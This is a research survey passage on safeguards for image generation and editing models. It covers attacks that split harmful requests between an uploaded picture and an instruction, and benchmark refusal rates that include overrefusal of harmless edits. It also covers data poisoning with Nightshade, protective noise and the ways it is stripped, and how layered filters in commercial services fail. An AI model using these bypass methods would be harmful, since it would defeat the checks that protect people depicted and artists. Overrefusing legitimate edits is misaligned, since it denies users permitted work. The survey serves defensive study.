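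One response is to rehearse more kinds of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues widened IMMA's rehearsal to cover one of the variations that had defeated it. The score stayed between 15.2 and 22.1 when the fine-tuning fell within the new rehearsal, but further variation of the same kind still lowered it to between 4.4 and 12.8. The developer has to choose the rehearsal before releasing the weights, so anyone who downloads them can choose fine-tuning that it didn't cover.

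## Uploaded pictures as an attack on editing models

Unlike fine-tuning, uploading a picture does not require access to a model's weights or to a service that offers training. Many services now edit a user's picture according to a written instruction, and a filter that checks only the instruction misses whatever the picture contributes.

### How the picture enters the model

FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing version of the FLUX generator, combines the instruction's text tokens, the patches of the uploaded picture and the patches of the new picture into one sequence. The new patches begin as noise. A position code marks which picture each patch belongs to. Attention runs over the whole sequence, so every new patch can draw on the words, the upload and the other new patches.

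Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, averaged the attention weights between the text, upload and new-image tokens over ten prompts. When a FLUX model generated a picture from text alone, the words had most of their influence in the first three steps. After that, the new image's patches mostly attended to one another. When the model edited an upload, the upload had the most influence for most of the steps, and the instruction mattered less.

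Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what determines a picture, but tests of concept erasure support the same conclusion. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, ESD, which targets the response to a concept's name, reduced pictures with nudity from 449 to 193. The experimenters then uploaded unsafe pictures made from these prompts. The editing model returned nudity in 402 cases without a defence and in 397 with ESD. ESD did better on uploads made from I2P prompts, reducing the number from 175 to 94.

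### When neither part is harmful alone

The simplest attack of this kind is to upload a harmful picture with an instruction such as "improve the quality". Attacks are harder to detect when the picture and the instruction each look harmless on their own. For example, a company's logo and an instruction to print it on a medicine box are both ordinary, but the result could be a counterfeit. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also showed in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* that instructions displayed inside a picture can escape text checks.

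Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, measured the effect of splitting a harmful request between text and a picture. They wrote 781 descriptions of unwanted pictures and turned them into several kinds of request, including text alone and a harmless-looking picture with a harmless-looking instruction. Because the intended result stayed the same, differences in the rate of harmful results should mainly reflect the form of the request.

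Splitting the request raised the rate from 26.4% to 29.0% for GPT-5 and from 44.0% to 51.6% for Gemini 2.5. Combining two uploaded pictures raised GPT-5's rate further, to 34.8%, but left Gemini's at 43.5%, close to its original 44.0%. All eight open models that accepted both kinds of request had a lower rate with a picture than with text alone. Qwen-Image's, for example, fell from 73.1% to 57.4%. These models generate a picture whether or not the request is safe, so their rates were probably lower because they often failed to carry out the edit.

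Lee and colleagues argue that better models are less safe, but their evidence for pictures is a correlation of 0.53 across four models, which could easily be due to chance.

### Nine instructions for every picture

EditSafetyBench tests how much a system's decision depends on the picture. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 660 pictures from UnsafeBench, 30 safe and 30 unsafe for each of its 11 categories. Half of the pictures were AI-made. To avoid borderline cases, they chose the safe pictures with the lowest scores from OpenAI's moderation tool and the unsafe ones with the highest.

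Each picture comes with the same nine instructions, which gives 5,940 requests. Three instructions are neutral and ask for better quality, adjusted brightness or a crop. Three ask for edits that reduce risk, such as blurring sensitive details. The other three ask the system to add harmful content or strengthen its effect.

If the unsafe pictures had come with different instructions, a higher refusal rate for them could have been due to the wording. With identical instructions, the words contribute equally to both groups, so any consistent difference must come from the pictures. The effect of the picture is therefore

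share of requests allowed for safe pictures − share allowed for unsafe pictures

calculated separately for each kind of instruction.

The researchers tested Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen image editor. They ran Qwen both as an online service and as an open model on their own computers. The table shows the share of requests each system allowed.

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, online | Qwen, local |
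|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 89.4% | 93.2% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 88.8% | 92.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Safe | Harmful | 13.1% | 18.5% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 75.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 79.8% | 79.5% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 12.7% | 18.3% | 87.7% | 100% |

Gemini refused 87.1% of the requests with harmful instructions, but only 24.2% of those that combined an unsafe picture with a neutral instruction. GPT's rates were 81.6% and 22.4%. The term "vision-blind" in the title refers to this difference. It is an exaggeration, because the pictures did affect both models' decisions. With neutral instructions, an unsafe picture lowered the share of allowed requests by 13.6 percentage points for Gemini and 15.7 for GPT.

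With harmful instructions, the picture made a difference of only 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. Yang, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the text overrides the picture. But even a system that judged both well would refuse a harmful instruction whatever the picture, so the neutral instructions are the better test of this claim.

A comparison with the moderation tool supports their claim more strongly. The tool rated unsafe pictures with neutral instructions as riskier on average than safe pictures with harmful instructions (0.195 against 0.113), but Gemini allowed 75.8% of the first group and 13.1% of the second.

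GPT's refusals may also depend more on particular words than on meaning. GPT refused one of the harmful instructions every time and allowed another in a third of cases, although the moderation tool scored both the same.

The local Qwen model never refused a request. The online service is based on the same open model but blocked 12.0% of neutral requests about unsafe pictures, probably because of the software around the model. The service returned error messages instead of refusals, so the experimenters counted both errors and refusals as blocks.

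### Which pictures the systems noticed

The systems reacted most strongly to sexual pictures. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of requests about safe pictures in this category and 24.4% of those about unsafe ones. GPT allowed 60.4% of the requests about safe pictures and 14.8% of those about unsafe ones. Even the online Qwen service, which let most other requests through, blocked 61.9% of those about unsafe sexual pictures.

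Sexual content is one of 11 categories, each with the same number of pictures, but it accounts for 43% to 52% of the total effect of unsafe pictures in the three online systems. In the other ten categories, an unsafe picture lowered the share of allowed requests by only about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. In the hate category, GPT allowed slightly more requests about unsafe pictures than about safe ones (68.1% against 65.9%).

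Yang, Wu and colleagues attribute the exception to long experience with nudity detectors. Hateful and political pictures depend more on context, which makes them harder to recognise. Published rules don't explain the differences between systems. GPT allowed 70.4% of requests about unsafe political pictures and Gemini 34.8%, although OpenAI's policy explicitly covers such content and Google's does not mention it.

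These figures show only whether a system accepted an instruction, and a system that accepts a neutral instruction may still return a harmless picture. It is also debatable whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, since the violence is already in the picture and the user may be a journalist. The nine instructions were not optimised to get past a filter, so the test provides little evidence of how the systems would handle a determined attacker.

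### The harmless edits that systems refuse

Gemini and GPT refused requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful almost as often as neutral requests to improve it. Gemini refused 20.2% of instructions to hide or blur the unsafe content and 24.2% of neutral instructions. GPT refused 20.5% and 22.4%, respectively.

Gemini and GPT also refused some ordinary edits of safe pictures that resembled a risky subject. When given the same instructions for 200 everyday pictures from MagicBrush, a collection for testing image editors, Gemini blocked 3.6% of the neutral and risk-reducing requests and GPT blocked 0.7%. The paper compares these rates with 14.0% and 11.5% for the safe pictures in EditSafetyBench, but the latter figures also include risk-reducing edits of unsafe pictures. The paper's table gives 10.9% and 7.0% for the safe pictures alone, so the effect is smaller than reported but still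 clear.

### Checking the upload

An operator can run an image filter on the upload before editing begins. This filter should catch many of the unsafe pictures that the tested systems accepted, but it will work better for some kinds of content than others. On UnsafeBench, the source of EditSafetyBench's pictures, the filter that Piao and colleagues trained did well on sexual content but had an F1 of only 50.6 for hate. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 91.4 for its own filter across several image datasets, while LlamaGuard3-Vision, an older filter, scored 0.25 on weapons.

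Even a perfect upload filter would perform poorly on EditSafetyBench. It would correctly block every neutral edit of an unsafe picture, but it would also block every request to blur one. Those requests make up 33% of the edits that the benchmark considers harmless, and the filter would wrongly refuse them all, whereas Gemini wrongly refuses 14.0% of harmless edits. The filter would also accept every harmful instruction that came with a safe picture.

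Attackers can also exploit strict safety checks. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made nearly invisible changes to harmless pictures so that safety filters would reject ordinary requests about them. The attack succeeded in 84% of cases on four filters. Someone who spread such pictures could make a service refuse legitimate users. A picture's owner might welcome the refusals, however, and *MIRAGE* (2026) proposes using the same effect to protect pictures from unwanted edits.

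### Judging picture and instruction together

A joint check gives one model both parts of the request. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a version in which the filter receives the request, a list of unsafe categories and, optionally, the result. It labels the request and the result separately as safe or unsafe. Yang, Wu and colleagues suggest combining a filter that reads a written policy with a rule about the purpose of the edit. The system could then blur an unsafe picture but refuse to make it more striking. They did not build or test such a system.

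Hou and colleagues tested a joint check of the instruction and the upload on the local Qwen editor, which already encodes both with a vision-language model. Before editing, they prompt this model to judge whether the result would be safe, appropriate and legal. The model reasons about the request in words, which puts the harmful intention back into text, where its safety training works better. The check reuses the editor's encoding, so it adds little computation.

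The attack success rate fell from 100% to 66.9%, but still ranged from 8.1% to 100% depending on the category. The check was weaker against fabricated or misleading information, because recognising it often requires up-to-date knowledge of the world.

In a separate test that mixed attacks with harmless requests, the check recognised about 75% of attacks, compared with about half without the reasoning step. The 75% figure is hard to reconcile with the main result, since a check that caught that many attacks should let only 25% succeed. The separate test used just a tenth of the attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

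The check could refuse roughly one harmless edit in four. Its AUC was 75.7%. If Hou and colleagues calculated this from yes-or-no verdicts, it is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless requests accepted. With 75% of attacks caught, about 76% of harmless requests would be accepted.

A filter that sees both the picture and the text can still fail to connect them. *SingGuard* found hateful memes the hardest of its picture collections for every model tested, because their meaning depends on reading the caption and the picture together. *COMIC* (2026), a study of chat models that accept pictures, points out that judging a request as a whole can miss harm that depends on one small detail. Stable Diffusion's safety checker had a similar weakness.

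### Checking the result against the original

Some harmful edits, such as removing a photographer's watermark or altering a date on a document, produce pictures that look harmless. An ordinary image filter will not flag the finished picture. It would also need the original to identify what changed and classify the change as acceptable or not.

Vision-language models can judge finished pictures fairly well. In *UniSAFE*, the average ratings of three such models had a correlation of 0.962 with people's ratings. But Lee and colleagues used the models to score the systems after generation, so the figure doesn't show how many harmless edits the models would block if used as filters. Two of the three models were also made by companies whose commercial systems they were judging.

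Small models may miss subtle changes. When Hou and colleagues compared judges, a two-billion-parameter model recognised a valid edit in 57.2% of cases, compared with 86.4% for people. Editing models are also questionable judges of their own results. Most systems in *UniSAFE* agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time on whether their own results were unsafe.

A system can also inspect the new picture during denoising. UVR (Unified Visual Safety Regulator), the method of Yang, Li and colleagues, compares each new patch with stored examples of unsafe patches. It marks a patch if

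(1/N) Σ (p · u_i) / √D ≥ τ

where p is the patch's vector, u_1 to u_N are the stored examples, D is the length of the vectors and τ is a threshold. UVR then weakens the marked patches' attention to the upload and the instruction, so they take more of their content from the safe parts of the new picture. Two example pictures were enough to supply the stored patches.

UVR reduced the number of edits with nudity from 402 to 151 when the uploads were made from adversarial prompts, while Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 319. When the uploads were made from I2P prompts, UVR reduced the number from 175 to 46. UVR barely changed the CLIP score on harmless edits (25.85 against 25.89). In text-to-image tests, generation with UVR took 21 seconds for a safe picture and 25 for an unsafe one, compared with 19 seconds without UVR and 31 with Safe Latent Diffusion.

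UVR needs stored examples of each unwanted subject and does not account for the user's reason for the edit. For medical, artistic and news pictures, its developers recommend adding human oversight or a context-aware check. An operator can also repair an unsafe result after generation, as *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes for pictures made from text.

### Rules for real people

An edit that is harmless for an invented character can harm a real person. *BODYBENCH* (2026) recounts, for example, that in January 2026 users of X had Grok make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Neither the picture nor the instruction reliably shows whether the person agreed. An operator could therefore refuse certain edits of any recognisable person, even if the user claims to have permission. A milder rule would lower the filter's threshold when the upload shows a real person, much as Stable Diffusion's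 safety checker lowers its thresholds for some pictures.

Both rules would also refuse some people who want to edit their own portraits. The rate of these refusals is difficult to measure, partly because researchers have good reasons not to test harmful edits on real people. *VETO* (2026), for example, used realistic but invented people to study defamatory edits. Such tests can show whether a system refuses a kind of edit, but not whether it recognises a real person or treats public figures and private individuals alike.

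## Invisible noise that protects pictures from editing and style copying

Adversarial changes to a picture can also serve its owner. Before publishing a photograph or painting, the owner adds protective noise, a nearly invisible change meant to stop a model from editing the picture or learning from it. The opponent is now the person who runs the model, who can choose the software, process the picture beforehand and try as often as necessary.

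### Small changes that add up

If x is the picture and d the change, the owner's program looks for a d that either minimises

‖Enc(x + d) − z_target‖²

or maximises

E ‖ e − e_θ(z_t, t, c) ‖²

while every entry of d stays between −ε and ε. Enc is the model's picture encoder, z_target is the latent of some other picture, and z_t is the noisy latent of x + d. Minimising the distance to z_target gives the model the wrong picture to work from. Maximising the denoiser's ordinary training loss makes the picture hard to learn from. Training lowers this loss by changing the weights, while the owner raises it by changing the picture.

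Colour values run from 0 to 255. With a limit of 16, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The program computes the gradient, moves every value a small step in the direction that strengthens the protection, cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. Suppose one number in the latent depends on 1,000 colour values, each with a weight of 0.01. If every value moves by 8 in the direction that raises the number, it rises by 80. If the directions are random, it typically changes by only √1000 × 0.08, or about 2.5.

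### Protection against editing

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj et al., 2023) introduces two versions of PhotoGuard. The encoder version moves the picture's latent towards that of a plain grey picture, so the editor loses most of the original but still follows the text. In one example, an edit meant to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding photograph still showed the men in wedding suits, but the picture had visible flaws.

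The diffusion version works on the whole editor f and minimises

‖f(x + d) − x_target‖²

where x_target is the picture the editor should produce instead of the requested edit. The wedding suits then disappeared as well. Computing this gradient through every denoising step needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps.

They tested both versions on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a limit of 16. The table compares edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals. Good protection means a high FID and a low SSIM, which measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical pictures.

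| Change to the picture | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion version | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The noise clearly has more effect than random noise, but these scores measure how much the edit changed, so a different but convincing edit would also count as protection. The experiment also tested the protected copy with a seed chosen because it gave a realistic edit of the original. This isolates the effect of the noise, but an opponent would try new seeds on the protected picture. *SPIN* (2026), a later protection method, measures success in much the same way on InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3.

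### Protection against learning a subject

AdvDM, introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), alters a picture to raise the denoiser's loss, drawing a new noise level and new noise at each step. It aims to make the protected picture improbable under the model, so that the model cannot extract its features. The training loss is an upper bound on −log P(x), so lowering it forces the probability up, but raising it does not necessarily force the probability down, and the case for AdvDM therefore rests on experiments.

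Liang and colleagues used textual inversion to learn a new word from each group of five pictures, then generated pictures with that word. For aeroplanes, protection with a limit of 8 raised the FID from 39.2 to 169.7. In a smaller test that varied the limit, a limit of 2 hardly changed the FID (54.5, against 54.0 without protection), but it reduced precision, which measures how closely the generated pictures resemble the training pictures, from 0.66 to 0.30. A limit of 8 reduced precision to 0.04. The evidence on artists' styles consists of sample pictures.

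DreamBooth is harder to defend against because it fine-tunes the model itself on a few photographs, until a rare word stands for the person in them. The noise has to disrupt a model that does not yet exist and will be trained on the noise. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, state the problem as

max over d of L(θ*, x), where θ* = the θ that minimises L_DB(θ, x + d)

L is the ordinary loss on the original photographs, and L_DB is DreamBooth's fine-tuning loss. IMMA has a similar structure, except that the developer changes the model's weights instead of the owner changing the photographs.

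The best version of Anti-DreamBooth approximates the solution in rounds. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on unprotected photographs, uses that copy to update the noise, and then trains the main model on the newly protected photographs. Versions that steered towards a fixed target picture gave almost no protection on the main test prompt.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, using four photographs of each of 50 people. Similarity measures how close the face-recognition embeddings of the generated pictures are to those of the real person.

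| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Four unprotected | 7% | 0.63 |
| Four protected | 63% | 0.33 |
| Three protected, one unprotected | 50% | 0.43 |
| Two protected, two unprotected | 29% | 0.53 |
| One protected, three unprotected | 8% | 0.61 |
| Four protected, then compressed as JPEG files | 8% to 19% | 0.49 to 0.59 |

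Forty people also looked at sets of six generated pictures and counted the good ones. Protection lowered the average number of good-quality pictures from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. The effect was weaker on a second collection of faces, where the share of pictures without a detectable face rose only from 10% to 31%.

Compression brought most of the faces back, according to Van Le and colleagues' own figures. That is a much larger loss of protection than they describe when they write that blurring or compression "slightly weakens the defense". They point out that an automatic quality score remained poor after compression. But they did not report the score for unprotected photographs compressed in the same way, so some of the damage may come from the compression itself.

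### Glaze and Nightshade

A style is harder to isolate than a face. Moving all of a painting's features at once would use up much of the permitted change on shapes and positions that have nothing to do with style. Glaze, a free program for artists, therefore starts by making a second version of the painting with the same content in another style T. As *Glaze* (2023) describes it, the program then minimises

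‖Φ(x + d) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(0, LPIPS(d) − p)

where Φ extracts features, Ω(x, T) is the version in the other style, and p limits the visible change as measured by LPIPS. The two versions differ mainly in style, so the noise mainly changes the style features. A model fine-tuned on the protected paintings should then imitate the wrong style.

The developers had artists judge imitations made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For four working artists, the judges rated the protection successful in 94.3% of cases, compared with 4.6% for unprotected paintings. The rate stayed above 85% when the developers added more noise to the protected paintings or compressed them, partly because the judges also counted an ugly imitation as successful protection. Of 1,156 artists surveyed, more than 92% were willing to post paintings with this amount of protective noise.

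Glaze targets people who fine-tune a model on one artist's work. Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the companies that train the base model. Its poisoned pictures look normal, but a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. After training on 50 such pictures, Stable Diffusion XL drew cows when asked for cars. Ordinary mislabelled pictures are easier to filter out, and it took 500 to 1,000 of them to achieve a similar effect.

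So few poisoned pictures can have an effect because most concepts are rare in the training data. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. That could still be almost 240,000 pictures, so 50 poisoned ones would presumably have more influence when a developer updates a model on a smaller, newer collection. The damage also spread to related words, and after about 250 separate attacks, one model could no longer draw meaningful pictures of anything.

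Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a deterrent. Website owners can ask companies not to collect their pictures but cannot enforce the request. If ignoring the request might damage their models, companies have a reason to license pictures instead.

### A user study with ordinary tools

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) found that earlier protections transferred poorly from one imitation method to another, so they combined several losses to make Mist transfer better.

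The experimenters played the part of a forger with only protected paintings to work from. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 paintings by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each protection they tried plain fine-tuning and four countermeasures, mostly assembled from existing software. Paid raters then compared each result with a picture from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected paintings. The score is

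success rate = share of raters who prefer the picture made from protected paintings

With ten prompts and five raters per comparison, each artist's score comes from 50 votes on quality and 50 on style. A score of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a score near 0% means it worked.

The best countermeasure had a median score above 40% against each of the three protections. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the model's earlier training on famous painters' work does not explain the result. Plain fine-tuning with a common script scored 30% against Glaze, although Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software.

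Hönig and colleagues describe their best results as indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. That is a little strong for a score just above 40%, since raters still preferred the imitation of unprotected art in more than half of the comparisons. The researchers also report that choosing the best of the four countermeasures for each picture beat the unprotected baseline, partly because this gave them four attempts against one. Even a slightly worse imitation can harm an artist, though, if it is good enough to take away customers.

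The raters were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The results also varied widely between artists, who had no way to check how well a tool protected their own work.

### Detecting and removing the noise

Unlike the countermeasures in that study, LightShed (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) depends on recognising a particular protection. According to the University of Cambridge, it checks whether a picture carries known protective noise, models the noise from publicly available examples, and restores the picture to its unprotected form. It detected Nightshade's noise with 99.98% accuracy.

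Detection alone would do Nightshade's users little harm, because a company that discards every marked picture is doing what the artists wanted. Removing the noise is the greater threat, because the company can then train on the picture without risk to its model. The university says LightShed removed the noise effectively, but the 99.98% figure applies only to detection.

The researchers published their findings as a warning. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that the tools give "only a false sense of protection". The researchers share the code only on request and for research.

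### Why the owner is at a disadvantage

Once someone has downloaded a picture, its owner can no longer change the protection on that copy. A new version of the protection tool helps only with copies published afterwards, and an internet archive may keep older copies. After Hönig and colleagues told Glaze's developers of their results, version 2.1 added protection against the countermeasures in the study, but pictures already published with earlier versions remained exposed.

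Someone trying to defeat the protection can wait for better tools and needs only one that works. If a protected picture has a 90% chance of withstanding any one method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, its chance of withstanding ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that the threat grows even if no one develops new attacks, because general image models keep improving.

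Many owners also have unprotected pictures online already. In the Anti-DreamBooth test, the protection nearly disappeared when three of the four photographs were unprotected. For style copying, Glaze's developers report that 87.2% of judges still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of the paintings carried the noise. The two tests used different tasks and judges, so they do not show which method works better when only some pictures are protected.

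### Compression and resizing

Protective noise often has to survive ordinary handling before any opponent appears, because many websites compress and resize uploads. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and much of the noise consists of fine detail. A program can allow for this by testing the noise on processed copies while computing it:

maximise the average of L(T(x + d)) over many transformations T

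Here L is whatever loss the method increases. *VETO* computes the loss on the compressed picture. Because JPEG rounds numbers, its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so *VETO* passes the gradient back with an approximation that ignores the rounding.

Another option is to raise the limit on d, but then the noise becomes visible. *DCT-Shield* (2025) instead computes the noise in the frequency components that JPEG stores, so less of it is lost when the file is saved as a JPEG.

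Resizing a picture can also remove the protective noise. If a program shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, changes of +8 and −8 to two neighbours cancel out, while a change of +8 to both remains. Noise that varies slowly across the picture should therefore survive resizing better, but it may be easier to see. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) proposes a protection designed to work across different picture sizes.

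### Newer editors

Most of the results above come from Stable Diffusion, and the noise transferred well between its versions. Anti-DreamBooth noise computed on version 1.4 prevented face detection in 62% of pictures generated by version 2.1, almost as many as noise computed on 2.1 itself. Protection transfers less reliably to unrelated models. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that protections computed on one model often weaken when the opponent edits with another, and *MIRAGE* reports that existing methods cannot protect pictures from some newer editors.

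Noise computed for a U-Net may have little effect on newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which are transformers. *Copying As Defense* (2026) notes that the older methods of computing noise are still usable, and adapts several of them to FLUX.1 Kontext and another recent editor, FIBO Edit. Its own method is designed to make the editor copy the uploaded picture instead of changing it. Recomputing the noise for a new editor protects pictures published from then on, but not those already online.

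Noise computed for one model can still protect pictures from other models in the same family. *VETO* computed noise on a version of FLUX.2 stored at reduced precision. The noise also worked on the more precise version, on versions adapted for speed or style, and on a smaller model from the same family. These results do not show how well the noise would work against another company's editor.

### Raising the cost

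The developers of these tools did not promise permanent protection. Salman and colleagues accept that people could forge pictures long before diffusion models existed. They aim to make forgery with AI slower and harder, so that fewer people bother. Glaze's developers call their program a "necessary first step" that might help artists until laws catch up, and warn users that future attacks could defeat it.

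Making pictures harder to misuse is a reasonable goal, but its value depends on how much harder misuse becomes. Hönig and colleagues respond that their countermeasures took little skill and used techniques that existed before the protections did. They also warn that an artist who trusts the noise may publish work that would otherwise have stayed private. Protective noise could still stop a casual user who uploads a picture to one editor and gives up when the result looks wrong. It is much weaker against someone who wants a particular artist's style and is willing to try several tools.

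Salman and colleagues proposed that the companies that build the models should help protect pictures. A company could offer a service that adds the noise, then train each new model to respond to the same noise so that older pictures stay protected. GuardDoor, as described in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), follows a similar idea. Its developers fine-tune the model's autoencoder to turn any protected picture into a fixed pattern, which leaves nothing to edit.

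Such a scheme works only in models from companies that take part. It is also safer when the model runs on a company's own servers, because users can retrain the autoencoder of an open-weights model to ignore the noise, much as fine-tuning can restore an erased concept.

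## How layered safeguards have held up in commercial services

A company that runs its image generator on its own servers can put several checks between a request and the finished picture. Every check misses something, but a forbidden picture reaches the user only if all of them miss it. The protection depends on how often each check fails and whether they fail on the same requests.

### Diffusion models and other designs

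Most of the attacks described so far were developed on diffusion models, but some of the largest commercial services now use other kinds of generator. OpenAI (2025) describes its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and the generator that replaced it in ChatGPT as autoregressive. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, as a language model does with text. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the newer generator is part of the chat model and can use all of the knowledge in that model.

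Developers have mostly not disclosed the design of later products. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the generator works. A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) names the multimodal model the image generator is based on and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture. The commercial FLUX models, however, are known to use flow matching.

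A generator's design determines which safeguards a company can use. Steering and most concept-erasure methods have no direct equivalent in a generator without a denoiser. OpenAI's two system cards are mainly about prompt and image filters, which work with any design.

### The checks in use

| Stage | Safeguard in ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Training | Filters reduce explicit and other harmful material in the data |
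| Request | A language model refuses requests that break the rules |
| Before generation | A monitor checks the text and any uploaded pictures |
| Finished picture | The same monitor checks the result before the user sees it |
| Afterwards | Automated systems and human reviewers look for repeated misuse |

The monitor is a model that accepts both text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's content rules and the purpose of a request. Because the same monitor works at two stages, a harmful subject that it fails to recognise may pass both times.

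Version 2.0 first checked each request with a set of classifiers. For version 2.5, OpenAI replaced them with a language model and added a combined analysis of the uploaded picture and the instruction to detect malicious edits. Tests with EditSafetyBench had shown that earlier editors relied mainly on the instruction. OpenAI gives no separate results for the combined analysis, so it is unclear how much it has helped.

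The two cards describe account suspensions only in connection with biological misuse. This is an unusual concern for an image generator, but a picture can contain a diagram or a page of text. A bioweapons expert who examined infographics made by Images 2.0 at OpenAI's request judged a few accurate enough to possibly help a novice with a harmful task. The company therefore has its monitor check all inputs and outputs for dangerous biological information. It tested the monitor on 772 such pictures and reports precision and recall comparable to those of its text filters, but gives neither figure.

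Google's cards contain much less about safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) give the same short list as the card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, including dataset filtering, several kinds of safety training, and filters in the finished product. The Flash-Lite card rates picture quality on 13 tests, with margins of error, but none of the three cards reports how often harmful pictures are shown or harmless requests refused.

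### Adding up the layers

Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the shares of forbidden pictures that three checks miss. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

M = m₁ · m₂ · m₃

Three checks that each miss 10% of harmful images will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10%, the same as one check alone, if they all miss the same images. The individual miss rates are therefore not enough to tell how well the whole system works.

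Even a small weakness shared by all three checks can greatly reduce the benefit of combining them. Suppose that none of the checks recognises 2% of forbidden pictures, and that their errors on the rest are independent. If each check misses 10% of forbidden pictures overall, it must miss about 8.2% of the rest. Together, the three then miss 2% + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05%. This is about twenty times the 0.1% they would miss if all their errors were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

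OpenAI published enough data on Images 2.0 to compare this calculation with a real system. Its testers generated pictures from prompts written to break the rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the testers used the consensus. They measured the prompt check and the image check separately on every picture the grader marked as a violation, so the counts include pictures that both checks missed.

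Images 2.0 has a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it generates an image. The table shows results for both. The figures for independent errors come from multiplying the two miss rates.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations missed by the image check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
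| Violations missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, as measured | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Undetected violations among all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In both modes, the measured result is close to what independent errors would produce. In standard mode, 27 pictures got past both checks. Independent errors would have let through about 20, and 87 would have got through if the prompt check had caught nothing that the image check missed. The prompt check did slightly worse on the pictures that the image check missed, catching 60 of the 87 (69%), compared with 77% of all violations.

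### When the model itself is a layer

The last row of the table, for thinking mode, is less encouraging. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, which makes the model itself another layer of protection. Thinking mode produced about 70% fewer violations than standard mode, but the two checks caught a smaller share of them. Undetected violations made up 0.84% of all pictures, almost the same as in standard mode. If the checks had worked as well as they did in standard mode, the figure would have been only 0.26%.

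The most likely explanation is that the thinking mode refused or altered the requests that were easiest to recognise, which the filters would have caught anyway, so the remaining harmful pictures came from requests that were harder for every layer. The errors of the prompt and image checks were nearly independent of each other, but both checks seem to fail in many of the same cases as the model's own judgement.

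The comparison is not exact because OpenAI ran the same prompts several times in thinking mode to collect enough violations, so a few difficult prompts could account for many of the 464 pictures. The company presents thinking mode as an improvement because it produces fewer harmful pictures to begin with. That helps if a filter fails, but it made almost no difference to the final result in this test.

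### Results by subject

The card for Images 2.5 reports an end-to-end test of two new models, Sunburst and Flare, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst showed a harmful picture for 1.09% of prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, either overall or for any single subject.

The next table shows some results for Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of blocked prompts among those that were either blocked or produced a harmful picture.

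| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown | Blocked, as share of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
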